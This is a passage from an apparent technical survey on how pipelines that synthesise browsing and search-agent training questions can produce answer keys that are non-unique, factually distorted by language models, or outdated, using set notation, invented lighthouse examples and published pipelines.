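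A failed search for rivals does provide some evidence of uniqueness, and the earlier formula gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose a check finds each existing rival with probability d. The expected number it misses is λ(1 − d), so if it finds none,

P(unique | no rival found) ≈ e^(−λ(1−d))

With d = 0.9, a clean result raises the chance of uniqueness from 37% to about 90% for the question with one expected rival, but only to 37% for the blurred question with ten. After the same clean result, a vague question is therefore much less likely to have a unique answer than a precise one. *Marco DeepResearch* describes the output of its loop as having "high-confidence" uniqueness. That is reasonable if its Attacker is good at finding rivals, but how high the confidence should be depends on d and on how vague the original clues were.

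Repeating the check has limited value because agents that use the same search engine and page reader tend to miss the same things. *FineVerify* gives the example of a question about the countries with the most mammography machines in 2023. The correct answer was Finland, but the checker couldn't confirm it because the relevant page shows figures for 2022 unless the reader changes the year with an on-page control. That checker would also miss, on every run, a rival answer whose evidence was behind the same control. A complete list of candidates would avoid this problem, and some pipelines use a closed database for that reason, but they can then prove that an answer is unique only within that database.

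## Knowledge-graph and set-theoretic construction, and what its uniqueness guarantee covers

Some pipelines decide a question's logical structure before a language model words the question. Each clue then stands for a set of entities, and the answer is whatever belongs to all the sets. If the facts are in a database, a program can count the entities that meet every clue.

### Questions as sets

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *WebShaper*, build questions from a unit they call a knowledge projection. They treat a relation R, such as "born in", as the set of all pairs of entities that it connects. For any set of entities V,

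R(V) = { u : for some v in V, the pair (u, v) or (v, u) is in R }

If R is "born in" and V contains only the year 1874, R(V) is everyone born in 1874. The definition ignores the direction of the relation, which is harmless for births. But if R is "taught" and V is {Plato}, R(V) contains both Socrates, who taught Plato, and Aristotle, whom Plato taught. The wording of the question has to specify whether the answer is someone who taught Plato or someone he taught.

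Union makes a condition broader: the players active in 2004 or 2005 are R({2004}) ∪ R({2005}). Tao and colleagues prove that R(S₁) ∪ R(S₂) = R(S₁ ∪ S₂), so both years can go into a single set. Intersection combines clues that must all hold. The general form of a question's target set is

T = R₁(T₁) ∩ R₂(T₂) ∩ … ∩ Rₖ(Tₖ)

Each Tᵢ is either a listed set, such as {2004, 2005}, or another target set with its own clues. The task is to find the members of T. The definition doesn't require T to have exactly one member, so T can have many members or none.

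The language model that writes the questions works with a flatter version, a list of triplets. "Which lighthouse did an engineer born in 1831 design?" becomes [T, designed by, X] and [X, born in, 1831], where T and X are variables and 1831 is a constant. The constants are short phrases in ordinary language that a model can read, but they aren't linked to a database, so the pipeline can't calculate how many members T has.

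### Layer-by-layer expansion

Tao and colleagues started with 18,000 simple questions, which they wrote from random walks through Wikipedia and filtered by repeated attempts to answer them. An agent called the Expander then makes the questions harder. It takes the constants at the outer ends of the triplet graph one at a time, searches the web for facts about each, and writes a sub-question that the constant is supposed to answer. The constant becomes a variable, and the constants in the sub-question become the new outer ends. In the lighthouse question, 1831 might become "the year in which a certain bridge opened". Expanding only at the outer ends keeps known facts away from the target, because a known fact near the target might let an agent skip the rest of the chain.

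Tao and colleagues state that the expanded question always has the same answer as the original. The notation itself shows when this fails. Let c be the constant, and let K be the set of entities that meet all the other clues. The original answer set is R({c}) ∩ K. Now replace c with a sub-question whose answer set S contains c. By the union rule,

R(S) = R({c}) ∪ R(S without c)

so R(S) contains all of R({c}), and therefore

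R({c}) ∩ K ⊆ R(S) ∩ K

The answer set can grow but never shrink. It stays the same if S is exactly {c}. If S has other members, the answer set grows if and only if at least one of them leads to a new entity that also meets the remaining clues.

The lighthouse table shows both outcomes. Only Carrow Point was first lit in 1874. Suppose the Expander replaces 1874 with "a year in which a storm sank the island ferry", and this happened in both 1874 and 1876. Port Evrin, first lit in 1876, now fits too. A clue that the tower has red bands would exclude Port Evrin, whose tower is white. But if a storm also sank the ferry in 1878, Skellin Rock would fit both clues, because it was first lit that year and its tower has red bands.

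The derivation also assumes that c satisfies the sub-question. If it doesn't, S does not contain c, and the expansion can remove the keyed answer.

The Expander's checks don't establish that S is exactly {c}. The model QwQ checks whether the constant is the right type of thing, such as a year when the sub-question asks for a year. Tao and colleagues say explicitly that it does not check whether the constant is strictly the answer. QwQ also tries to answer the sub-question from memory, and the pipeline rejects the sub-question as too easy if QwQ gives the constant. QwQ therefore gave a different answer to each sub-question that was kept. Most of those answers were probably wrong, but some may also have been valid.

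The risk grows with each expansion. If each sub-question had an independent 95% chance of fitting only its constant, there would be a 74% chance that all six sub-questions did so after six expansions. Some of the remaining questions would still have a single answer because of their other clues.

One of the paper's sample questions has the same weakness at its last step. It asks for the title of a section whose author also wrote an article about contact between the medieval Norse and Native North Americans, and it gives further clues about the journal that published the article. The answer key is "Thule Prehistory of Canada", but the clues only help identify the author, so any other section by that author would fit equally well.

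Tao and colleagues compared their data with a version that the Expander wrote in ordinary language throughout. All three models they tested did better when trained on the formal version. Tao and colleagues attribute this partly to more consistent question-answer pairs. That may be right, but the comparison measured the trained agents' scores, and data can raise those scores even if many of its answer keys are incomplete.

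### A formula and a sentence that disagree

Tao and colleagues illustrate the notation with a question about a football player who belonged to an East German team in the 2004–05 season. The paper gives the question as a set formula, as triplets and as a sentence, but the three versions don't match.

| Version | Team's founding year | Player's year of birth |
|---|---|---|
| Set formula | 1996 | 1900 to 1999 |
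| Triplets | 1966 | "90s" |
| Sentence | 1966 | "90s" |
| Danny Kukulies of Berliner FC Dynamo, a listed answer | 1966 | 1980 |

The formula's 1996 looks like a typing error, since the intended team, Berliner FC Dynamo, was founded in January 1966. The birth years are a bigger problem. Stats Crew's career statistics page *Danny Kukulies* gives the player's date of birth as 19 February 1980, which fits the formula's range but not the sentence's 1990s. Anyone born in the 1990s would have been at most 15 when the season ended. Kukulies fits only if the founding year is taken from the sentence and the birth years from the formula. An agent that checked birth dates against the sentence would have good reason to reject this answer.

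Correcting both slips would still leave more than one answer. The paper itself lists Robert Rudwaleit and Danny Kukulies, followed by an ellipsis. The clues about the team also fit at least two clubs. East Germany set up ten specially promoted football clubs between December 1965 and January 1966, and one of them, Union Berlin, was founded five days after Berliner FC Dynamo. Union's players from that season therefore belong in the answer set too.

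This example is an illustration in a paper, and the error may not appear in the training data. Still, it shows that a formal version of a question doesn't guarantee a correct sentence. The agent sees only the sentence, so even a perfect check of the formula wouldn't validate a question that says "90s" where the formula has a whole century.

### What a count inside a graph proves

With a knowledge graph, a program can count exactly how many entities match all of a question's clues. For each clue, it looks up every entity with the required relation, then intersects the resulting lists. If one entity remains, no other entity in the graph has all the required facts on record.

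The program can conclude that no other entity in the world fits only if it makes the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from the records as false. The open-world assumption treats a missing fact as unknown. Suppose a pipeline builds a question from two clues, that a lighthouse was first lit in the 1870s and that it has red bands. In the full table of eight lighthouses, both Carrow Point and Skellin Rock match. If the database lacks either fact for one of them, the program counts only one match.

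| State of the database | Matches found | Count |
|---|---|---|
| All eight lighthouses, with every field filled in | Carrow Point, Skellin Rock | 2 |
| Skellin Rock missing | Carrow Point | 1 |
| Skellin Rock present, but its tower colour left blank | Carrow Point | 1 |

With either gap, the program certifies Carrow Point as the only answer, although Skellin Rock still stands and still has red bands. It also treats the height clue as unnecessary, even though only that clue excludes Skellin Rock.

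The error runs in one direction if every fact in the graph is true and every clue requires some fact to be present. Adding missing facts can then create new matches but can't remove old ones. Writing Ans_G(C) for the matches in the graph,

Ans_G(C) ⊆ Ans(C)

The graph's count is thus the minimum number of correct answers, so a question with only one match may have others that the graph lacks. The count is still useful because it takes little computation and eliminates every question for which the graph already contains more than one answer.

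### InfoSeek's hierarchical constraints

InfoSeek, the system in *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research*, makes uniqueness part of the definition for questions without sub-questions: the answer set A must satisfy |A| = 1, which means that it has exactly one member. Writing S(c) for the set of entities that satisfy clue c, its formula for a question x with clues c₁ to cₖ and sub-questions y₁ to yₘ is

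H(x) = S(c₁) ∩ … ∩ S(cₖ) ∩ H(y₁) ∩ … ∩ H(yₘ)

According to the surrounding text, there should still be a single answer, but the formula no longer includes the condition |A| = 1. It also leaves out the relation between a sub-question's answer and the main answer. If the answer to x is a person and the answer to y is that person's university, H(y) contains a university, and its intersection with a set of people is empty. WebShaper's R(T) includes the relation by mapping the university to the people who studied there.

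A question described as having a unique answer may still have more than one. One of the paper's worked examples goes from the scientist who solved the Enigma code, Alan Turing, to his birthplace, London, and then asks which country has London as its capital. The paper gives England as the answer, but the United Kingdom fits just as well.

InfoSeek builds each question as a tree, working down from the answer. Its Planner agent picks an entity that the current clues don't yet identify, and its Browser agent selects several claims from that entity's web page that are meant to identify it when combined. If this worked for every hidden entity, each sub-question would have exactly one answer and the full question could not gain extra answers. This aim is stricter than WebShaper's type check. But the Browser takes its claims only from the entity's own page, which rarely mentions other entities that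 might also fit them.

A later check gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the pages used to build the question, mixed with unrelated documents. The pipeline drops the question if the model gets the answer wrong, finds several possible answers or can't solve it. Like OpenSeeker's check, this can't detect rival answers outside the supplied documents. The 52,138 questions cost $571.80 in total, or about 1.1 cents each, which is likely too little to pay for a thorough web search for rival answers.

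### SearchEyes's disambiguating constraints

In *SearchEyes*, Jiao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a graph to exclude particular rival answers to questions about images. Each question follows a path of three to five relations through a graph based on Wikidata5M, a large collection of Wikidata facts, and shows the starting entity only as a picture. At least one step on the path must have several possible targets, such as the step from an architect to one of their buildings.

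The pipeline then attaches a disambiguating constraint to the answer a. It looks for a relation r and an entity v such that

(a, r, v) is in the graph, and (u, r, v) is not in the graph for any sibling u

The siblings are the other entities that the last step of the path could have reached. For example, if an architect designed three museums, the constraint might be a prize that the graph records for only one of them.

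This test covers ambiguity in the last step but not in earlier ones. For example, a path might run from a pictured museum to its architect, then to another of the architect's buildings, and finally to the city where that building stands. The last step has only one target, so the answer has no siblings and any fact about the city passes the test. But the architect may have worked in six cities, and the added fact may be true of several of them.

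The test also treats a missing fact as false. Jiao and colleagues reduced the graph from 4.6 million entities and 20.6 million facts to 1.2 million entities and 5.8 million facts. They kept only entities with both a Wikipedia text and an image, and removed those with more than 500 connections. A museum without an image would drop out of the graph, so the test would no longer count it as a sibling.

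The question writer then hides some of what the graph specified. It replaces the constraint's entity v with a partial description, and it is told only to hint at the subject area of one step instead of giving the exact sequence of relations. Both changes can allow additional answers to fit the question. The paper's sample question is more explicit. It asks for the architect of a museum and then for that architect's most prestigious prize, so the last step depends on a judgement of prestige instead of a recorded fact.

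Jiao and colleagues also reduce the gap between the graph and the world by having the agent search a closed collection during training, with one Wikipedia document for each entity in the graph. The agent can't find a rival answer outside the collection, which makes the closed-world assumption more reasonable, though still not safe. A sibling's document may mention a prize that is missing from the graph, and an agent that reads it would have good evidence for a different answer.

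### LoHoSearch's control of candidate numbers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoHoSearch*, count candidates more systematically, though for a benchmark and not for training. Their graph has 7.62 million entities from English Wikipedia and 265 million hyperlinks between their pages. For a link from entity A to entity B, they define the candidate space as

S(A → B) = { e : e has the same type as A, and e's page links to B }

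In the simpler, tree-shaped questions, the answer's page links to three intermediate entities. Each link alone must leave more than three candidates, any two together must leave more than one, and all three must leave only the answer. The three clues in the original lighthouse question meet the same conditions. These rules keep the search long and ensure that every clue is necessary, at least inside the graph.

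The pipeline next replaces each of the three intermediate entities with a description made of one or two further links, and requires that the description also fit other entities. This makes the sub-questions ambiguous, so the final answer is unique only if no combination of the alternatives leads to a different answer. Zhao and colleagues describe a check that combines an alternative for one intermediate entity with the original versions of the other two. If each intermediate entity has three alternatives, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and the original and the nine single swaps account for only 10 of them. The check also rejects an alternative if it "uniquely determines the answer". Read literally, this would allow an alternative that leads to two new answers, although the actual program may be stricter than the description.

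For graph-shaped questions, the program searches the whole graph for any other set of entities with the same types and links. This search covers every combination of entities, so these questions have the stronger uniqueness guarantee.

Both methods count hyperlinks, but the finished question describes relations. If an album's page doesn't link to its producer's page, the album won't appear among the candidates even though it fits the clue. Requiring candidates to have an identical type can also exclude other valid answers. If Wikidata classes one record as an album and another as a compilation album, a count of albums misses the second, but a question that asks "which album?" allows both.

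Controlling the candidate space seems to make questions harder. When the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly, it made an average of 61 tool calls on LoHoSearch, compared with 35 on BrowseComp.

Zhao and colleagues recognise that turning a graph into a sentence can introduce ambiguity, so they had several search agents attempt each question and dropped any for which an agent found another valid answer. Human annotators reviewed the remaining questions and confirmed a unique answer for 70.8% of the 544 in the final benchmark. For the other 29.2%, about 159 questions, they searched thoroughly and found no second answer but could not rule one out. Some or all of those answers may be unique, but counting the answers in the graph could not confirm this, because another valid answer might be outside the graph.

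## False and distorted facts written in by language models

A program that counts matches in a graph treats every fact in the graph as true. Language models supply many of those facts, and they can change a fact when they extract it from a page, merge it with facts from other pages, or reword it for the question.

### Extraction, merging and rewriting

An extraction error can involve a detail that is on the page. Suppose a local history page says that the Carrow Point lighthouse "began work in 1874, replacing a tower of 1861". If a model records 1861 as the year the lighthouse was first lit, a check that only looks for the date on the page will pass the error.

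*MTA-Agent* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that builds questions about images one fact, or hop, at a time, with each hop about the answer to the previous one. Some chains reached Newark, California, and then continued with a fact about Newark, New Jersey. The merged description fit neither city, although each fact was true of one of them.

Rewriting can spoil a fact that the model extracted and matched correctly. Peng and colleagues print a sample chain that includes the question "From which lake does the Rum River in Anoka, Minnesota flow out?" The answer is Mille Lacs Lake. To hide the names, the pipeline describes the Rum River as "the river flowing out of the city". But the Rum River ends at Anoka, where it joins the Mississippi, so the description fits the Mississippi, which rises in a different lake. The next hop concerns the president who first placed Spirit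 Island, in Mille Lacs Lake, under federal protection. The final question drops "under federal protection", so the president seems to have

put an island in a lake.

Making a clue vaguer keeps it true only if the new wording follows from the old. The obfuscation rules in *Search More, Think Less* (2026) include two safe examples: 1949 becomes "the late 1940s", and winning the Nobel Prize twice becomes winning it "more than once". A third example, in which Steve Jobs becomes a Silicon Valley entrepreneur whose name starts with S, is riskier because the clue is true of his first name, but an agent that checks surnames would reject him. The accompanying selection criteria require coherent wording and an answer that a search can find, but they don't list truth as a separate condition.

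*Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) audits shopping queries that language models wrote to express given search conditions, and suggests some ways rewording fails. One author checked queries by hand and classed 25 as hallucinated. Fifteen left out a condition, such as the sort order or a search radius, nine altered a value, and one was ambiguous about a number. Five of the nine altered values reversed a direction, as when a minimum becomes a maximum. Leaving out a condition in a browsing question lets more answers fit. Reversing a condition can exclude the keyed answer, and so can changing a digit, as with the founding year in the football question from Tao and colleagues.

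### Pages about the wrong entity

Deng and colleagues check that each piece of evidence concerns the same real-world entity as the node in their graph. They list four ways this can fail. The table gives their examples, and the last column illustrates the false clue that could result from each.

| Failure | Intended entity | What the page describes | Possible false clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar names | "A Chemical Plant" | "A Organic Chemical Plant", a different company | the other company's founding year |
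| Ambiguous abbreviation | a research institute known as IIS | Internet Information Services, a piece of web server software | a software release date given as the institute's opening |
| Drift in time or place | the N-th director of a bureau | the previous director, or a bureau of the same name in another region | the previous director's years in office |
| Mismatched edition | season 3 of *The Voice of China* | the whole series, or another season | another season's winner |

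The confusion between an institute and a piece of software should be easy to catch because they are different types of thing. Confusion between a director and their predecessor is harder to detect because both held the same title at the same employer. Most facts about one are therefore true of the other, and a model may miss the few that aren't.

Some pipelines also derive new facts by combining records, which makes a mistaken identity harder to detect. For instance, Deng and colleagues combine records of two artists' concerts to derive the fact that both performed at the same venue. If the records refer to two halls with the same name, the derived fact is false. A web page is unlikely to contradict it, because the pipeline is designed to create relations that are unlikely to appear on any single page.

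Peng and colleagues found inconsistent entities in 15% of a sample of generated questions. They then had a model add a short description to each answer, such as "a city in CA, US" after Newark, and used the longer form when generating the next question. The rate fell to 3%. Four of the researchers labelled 100 questions in each round of development, so the improvement is probably real, but the rates are approximate.

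*GPTKB 2.0* (2026) reports merging errors in a database of facts drawn from a language model. The system was wrong 2% of the time when it merged two mentions with the same name, and 9% of the time when it treated two different names as aliases of one entity. A pipeline still can't avoid matching aliases entirely, because an unrecognised alias may look like a second valid answer.

Human question writers also confuse people who share a name. One BrowseComp question is about a book whose author supposedly returned to acting. Chen and colleagues' annotators could identify the book and its listed author from the answer key, but only further research showed that the returning actor was a different person with the same name.

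Checking each clue separately would not expose this error, because one page would confirm that someone with that name wrote the book and another would confirm that someone with that name went back to acting. A checker also has to establish that both pages concern the same person, for example by comparing birth dates or photographs. Chen and colleagues give this as one example of a flawed question and don't report how many others had the same problem.

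### False clues and false keys

Any false clue breaks the requirement that the keyed answer satisfy the whole question. The effect on the reward depends on where the false fact ends up. Take the original lighthouse question, whose key is Carrow Point, and suppose that the model changes only the decade:

| Decade in the question | Lighthouses that meet all three clues | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1870s (true) | Carrow Point | the key is correct |
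| 1880s (false) | none | the question has no valid answer |
| 1890s (false) | Hallin Ness | the key names the wrong lighthouse |

In the 1880s version, the answer key is still Carrow Point, the lighthouse that the question was meant to describe. An agent that correctly reports that no lighthouse fits gets 0, while one that ignores the date is left with Carrow Point and Hallin Ness and gets the full reward if it picks Carrow Point. In the 1890s version, an agent that checks every clue will find Hallin Ness and get 0.

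Something similar can happen with the Spirit Island question. Its key, the ship that took Woodrow Wilson to the peace negotiations after the First World War, is correct for the intended president, but an agent that traces the river out of Anoka reaches the wrong lake. An agent that skips the river and searches for Spirit Island can get the reward. In the BrowseComp case, an agent can also get the reward by matching the author and the actor by name alone.

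An answer key can also be false when every clue is true. If the question asks for Carrow Point's height and the model records the answer as 43 metres instead of 34, the clues still lead to the right lighthouse, but an agent that answers correctly scores 0.

### How errors add up

If each fact has a probability e of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the share of questions with n facts and no errors is

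P(no errors) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each fact has an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance that all ten facts in a question are correct is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Almost one question in five then contains at least one false fact.

| Error rate per fact | 3 facts | 5 facts | 10 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 2% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

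Errors are often not independent. If all ten facts in a question come from one page about the wrong company, they may all be wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer questions. If each fact has a 2% chance of being wrong, the share of questions with no errors could then be as high as 98%. It can't be lower than 80%, because with ten facts per question, at most 20% of questions can contain an error. The 82% estimate, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case.

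A pipeline needs an error rate of about 0.5% per fact to keep 95% of ten-fact questions free of errors, assuming errors are independent. If its models start at 2%, its checks have to remove three-quarters of the errors without adding new ones.

Peng and colleagues had human annotators examine 444 chains from the finished data, and the annotators confirmed 89.4% of the hop answers. If every hop had that accuracy and the errors were independent, about 64% of four-hop chains would be correct at every hop. The true figure could be from 58% to 89%, depending on how the errors cluster within chains. The 10.6% of answers that failed include errors from misread images and breaks in a chain's logic as well as invented facts.

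The position of an error in a chain also matters, because each hop starts from the previous answer. If the second hop identifies the wrong person, the pipeline may then collect accurate facts about that person. An agent that identifies the right person will then look for facts that are true of someone else.

### Checks during writing

One way to catch false facts is to compare each with the text it came from. In Peng and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5 summarizes part of a web page in 200 to 400 words. GPT-5.1 then uses the summary to write a question and answer, selects a supporting excerpt, and checks the pair against the excerpt. This should catch an answer that the excerpt doesn't support, but a mistake in the summary can pass because the excerpt comes from the summary. GPT-5 later checks the pair again with a live web search, which may catch such mistakes.

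Thakur and colleagues first have a model search the web, break the question into criteria, cite a page for each and correct the answer if necessary. Because the model sees the proposed answer from the start, it may look mainly for evidence that supports it. For the second check, they have a model answer the question from scraped pages before they compare its answer with the key. This check is better at finding false keys than false clues, because the model can reach the keyed answer without using every clue. Independent solvers have the same limitation.

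A pipeline can also test facts against other sources. Deng and colleagues reject a fact if its own source contradicts it, if other retrieved evidence does, or if it conflicts with facts already in the graph. This test works less well for the obscure subjects that their pipeline prefers, especially those without an English Wikipedia page, although the pipeline first removes subjects with too little evidence online. The order in which the pipeline collects facts may also matter, because accepting a false fact may lead it to reject a conflicting true one later.

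Neither kind of check covers errors introduced later, when a model rewrites the question. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a medical search project, reviews the wording after every round of obfuscation. It checks whether the replacements are natural and accurate, whether any names remain, whether the question is too easy and whether the answer is still unique. The question must go through at least five rounds and pass every check. Repeated review may catch more mistakes, but each round of rewriting can also introduce one. Comparing each new version with the original facts would be safer than comparing it with the previous version, because small changes can accumulate.

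A program could do part of this checking for dates and numbers, such as confirming that 1949 falls in the late 1940s or that 34 metres is more than 30. Deciding whether "the river flowing out of the city" is a fair description of the Rum River takes geographical knowledge. *ObfusQAte* (2025), a test of how well models handle obscurely worded questions, uses human reviewers to check that each rewritten question still refers to the right entity, asks for the same information and contains no new errors. The reviewers correct the wording where necessary. Human review would be expensive for a training set of tens of thousands of questions.

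### Measured error rates

There appears to be no published estimate of the share of facts that language models invent or distort when they write browsing questions. The available figures measure related problems.

Deng and colleagues manually audited 50 questions that their pipeline had accepted without revision. Of these, 96% had a correct answer, and 96% had sources that supported the facts needed to establish it. They also examined 50 drafts that their test agent had failed to solve and that the pipeline later repaired. Before repair, 88% had a correct answer and 86% had adequate sources. The audit left out unsolved drafts that the pipeline couldn't repair, so the rates for all unsolved drafts may well be lower.

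In *SAGE*, a search agent gave the stored answer in at least one of four attempts for 71% of first-draft questions, and for 87% after the question writer had revised them up to three times using the agent's attempts. The remaining 29% and 13% include sound questions that the agent failed to solve. Some of the matched answers may also be false, because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote and attempted the questions and could have misread a page the same way both times. The success rate for first drafts was 84% when the instructions didn't specify how many searches a question should need. Specifying a number may produce more errors, but it may also produce sound questions that are harder to solve.

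The audit of shopping queries reports a much higher rate, but only among queries that every tested search system failed. There were 927 of these out of 9,000, and a committee of judges labelled 345 of them (37.2%) as hallucinated. If the labels are right, at least 3.8% of all 9,000 queries were hallucinated. The audit doesn't establish how many of the queries that at least one system handled correctly were also hallucinated.

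## Answer keys that go out of date

An answer key can become invalid even if the pipeline extracted, merged and reworded every fact correctly, because the stored answer stays the same while the world and the web change.

### Three changes after a question is written

The invented lighthouses from the earlier table can illustrate all three.

| Change | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer changes | The question asks what now occupies the Carrow Point lighthouse, and the key is "a museum". The museum closes and a hotel moves in. | The key is wrong |
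| A new entity fits the clues | The question asks which lighthouse first lit in the 1870s is now a museum, and the key is Carrow Point. Dunvarra, first lit in 1871, opens a museum too. | The key is true but no longer unique |
| A supporting page disappears | The question asks for a red-banded lighthouse over 30 metres tall, first lit in the 1870s. The only page that lists the towers' heights goes offline. | The key is true and unique, but the question is unsolvable by search |

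Let Ans_t(C) be the answer set at time t. The key becomes wrong when it drops out of Ans_t(C), and it stops being unique when Ans_t(C) gains a second member. A lost page doesn't change Ans_t(C) and only limits what an agent can find out. A single event, such as the museum moving from Carrow Point to Dunvarra, can both make the key wrong and make a lighthouse that isn't in the key the correct answer.

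All three changes can lead to rewards for the wrong behaviour. After the museum closes, an agent that reads an old page gets a reward of 1, while one that reads the hotel's website gets 0. After the page of heights disappears, a careful agent can only narrow the answer to Carrow Point or Skellin Rock. If it picks one at random, it gets the full reward half the time.

Clues about present uses, current office-holders and running totals go out of date faster than clues about past events, such as the year a lighthouse was first lit, although historians may correct that year. A clue with "only" or "tallest" can become false even if nothing happens to the keyed entity, for example if someone builds a taller tower.

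A page can also change without disappearing. The blog post *pew research on link rot* (2024) distinguishes link rot, where an address stops working, from content drift, where it leads to different content. Drift is harder to notice. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) repeated recorded calls to online tools and data services. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% gave the same result as before, and nearly all the rest succeeded but returned something different. Breakage accounted for 0.4%. Many of the differences may be harmless, since a reordered list of search results also counts as different.

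Changes to web pages can invalidate answers within weeks. *EverydayBench* (2026) saved an agent's outputs on 77 everyday online tasks and repeatedly checked them against the live pages the agent had cited. The outputs stayed the same, but their average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30. Prices, review counts and availability change unusually quickly, so answer keys about historical facts should last much longer.

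In *WebFovea* (2026), a study of agents on live websites, the reference answer for 13 of 100 tasks either no longer matched the site or used a different definition of the quantity. The count doesn't separate outdated answers from differing definitions, which are a flaw in the question and unrelated to age.

### How fast supporting pages disappear

If each page has probability s of surviving a year, and pages disappear independently, the chance that a question with n supporting pages loses at least one is

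P(at least one page lost) = 1 − sⁿ

If each question relies on six pages, and each page has a 95% chance of surviving the year, about 26% of questions will lose at least one page (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). Six is realistic, since Chen and colleagues found an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question for BrowseComp-Plus.

The 95% is an assumption, but it can be compared with measurements. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) sampled about a million addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and tested whether they still opened in October 2023. The last column below applies the formula to the results.

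| Year the page was collected | Gone by October 2023 | Questions that would lose at least one of six pages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8% | 39% |
| 2022 | 15% | 62% |
| 2021 | 22% | 77% |
| 2013 | 38% | 94% |

A steady loss of 5% a year would remove 40% of pages in ten years, close to the 38% measured for pages from 2013. But the measured losses were faster early on, so 5% is probably too low for the first year or two, when developers are most likely to train on the questions.

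The last column may still be too pessimistic for browsing questions. Losses can cluster, as false facts can, because pages on one website often disappear together. With a 5% loss per page, the share of affected questions could be from 5% to 30%. Pipelines also choose their pages, and a Wikipedia article is likely to outlast a random page. Its sources may not last as long. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Wikipedia pages had at least one reference link to a page that no longer exists. An auditor could not trace a claim to a missing source, even though an agent could still read the article.

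A lost page doesn't always mean a lost fact, either. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared software documentation and code from October 2024 and October 2025. In one repository, the number of documents that supported answers to a set of test questions fell from 2,000 to 921, but it rose in three others. Archives also help a little. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that the organisation's Wayback Machine had preserved about 15% of otherwise dead pages. An agent benefits only if its tools can reach those copies.

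### When the source survives but the path to it breaks

Some questions come with a recorded path, the series of links that leads from a website's starting page to the page with the answer. The path can break while the answer page stays online. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a study of tasks that require several facts from different pages, reports how often this happened in an existing pool of web questions. The researchers had an agent check 3,099 English records against the live web:

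| Result of the check | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Path and answer both valid | 612 | 20% |
| Source valid, path broken | 1,289 | 42% |
| Verification failed | 1,198 | 39% |

For the records with broken paths, a second agent searched for a new route from the starting page to each source page. It ignored the old navigation labels, followed listings, and used keyword search when browsing failed. A program then checked that each page on the new route linked to the next. If a link was missing, the program looked for a detour up to three links deep and dropped the record if it found none. This process rebuilt 717 records. The pipeline also replaced their old answer keys with answers newly extracted from the source pages.

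Extracting the answer again is the important step, because a page that is still online may have changed. This makes the key match the page, but it doesn't show that the page is right or that no other answer fits. The 39% may include records that were faulty from the start and sound ones that the checking agent failed to confirm, so it isn't a measure of ageing.

A broken path matters most to an agent that has to navigate from a given starting page. An agent with a search engine may go straight to the source, so the question stays solvable but may take more or less work than its writer intended.

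### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Protects against | Remaining problem | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date the question | changed answers and new matches | lost pages and revised figures | the date has to survive obfuscation |
| Re-check the keys | all three changes, after they happen | changes between checks | repeated human or model work |
| Freeze the pages | all three, for agents that search only those pages | rival answers outside the collection | collecting and checking the pages |
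| Invent a world | all three | ambiguity that the pipeline itself creates | a smaller and simpler web |
| Generate new questions | long exposure to change | changes before the next update | computing time |

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 900 hand-written tasks, requires every task to specify a time or rely on a source that doesn't change, such as the 2020 census. One task asks for all countries with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data from 2023. The correct answer therefore stays the same if another country's population passes a million in 2026.

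The date fixes the year but not the version of the data. Another task is to find the years from 2020 to 2023 in which Nvidia's share price rose by more than 125% and the US economy grew by more than 2.5%, using two named websites as sources. If one site revised a year's growth from 2.5% to 2.6%, that year could become a correct answer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that keys can still go out of date when websites remove or change pages, and they recommend periodic manual review.

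A person writing a question can easily add a date. In an automated pipeline, adding a date conflicts with obfuscation, so the pipeline would have to preserve any date that keeps the answer key valid. A phrase such as "as of the end of 2023" need not make the question much easier, because it specifies when the clues are true and doesn't describe the answer.

**Re-checking.** People can re-check the answers in a small question set by hand. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes FreshQA, a small set whose annotators re-verify the answers every week. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) commits its team to periodic manual checks of 23 web addresses and 20 tasks. Checking a training set of 10,000 questions by hand even once would take thousands of hours.

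*PersonaTrail* (2026) first replays each recorded browsing path with a program, which takes less compute than using a language model. It keeps a task if at least three replays reach the recorded final page, and sends only the rest to a model for a closer look. This finds broken paths, but it doesn't detect changes to the content of the final page. *WebFovea* suggests storing a timestamped screenshot of the evidence with each answer, which would let a later checker compare it with the current page. Most pipelines already download the page text, so saving that with the key should take very little extra work.

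Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus around a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so the evidence available to an agent doesn't change over time. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and had it look for pages that supported each clue. They dropped 137 questions because one or more of the pages failed to download, and after human review 830 of the original 1,266 remained. They also removed 42 questions that needed distances from Google Maps, because stored pages can't calculate them.

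Each question was split into about seven simpler ones, and pages from the search results for each were added to make the search harder. In a test of the evidence, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given all the supporting documents. Annotators confirmed that the documents were sufficient for the remaining questions.

These checks establish that the stored pages support the key, but they don't test whether another answer on the open web also fits. As with a knowledge graph, the number of matches in the collection is only a minimum, so a ninth lighthouse that appears only on an unstored website would not be counted. The distracting pages make such an omission somewhat less likely, but they come from searches on separate parts of the question. These searches may find a page about another possible answer without finding the pages that confirm it fits the other clues.

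A larger collection doesn't solve this by itself. Chen and colleagues expanded theirs to 9.8 million documents to see whether systems would keep the same ranking. They didn't check the new documents for other valid answers, so an agent that found one would have been marked wrong.

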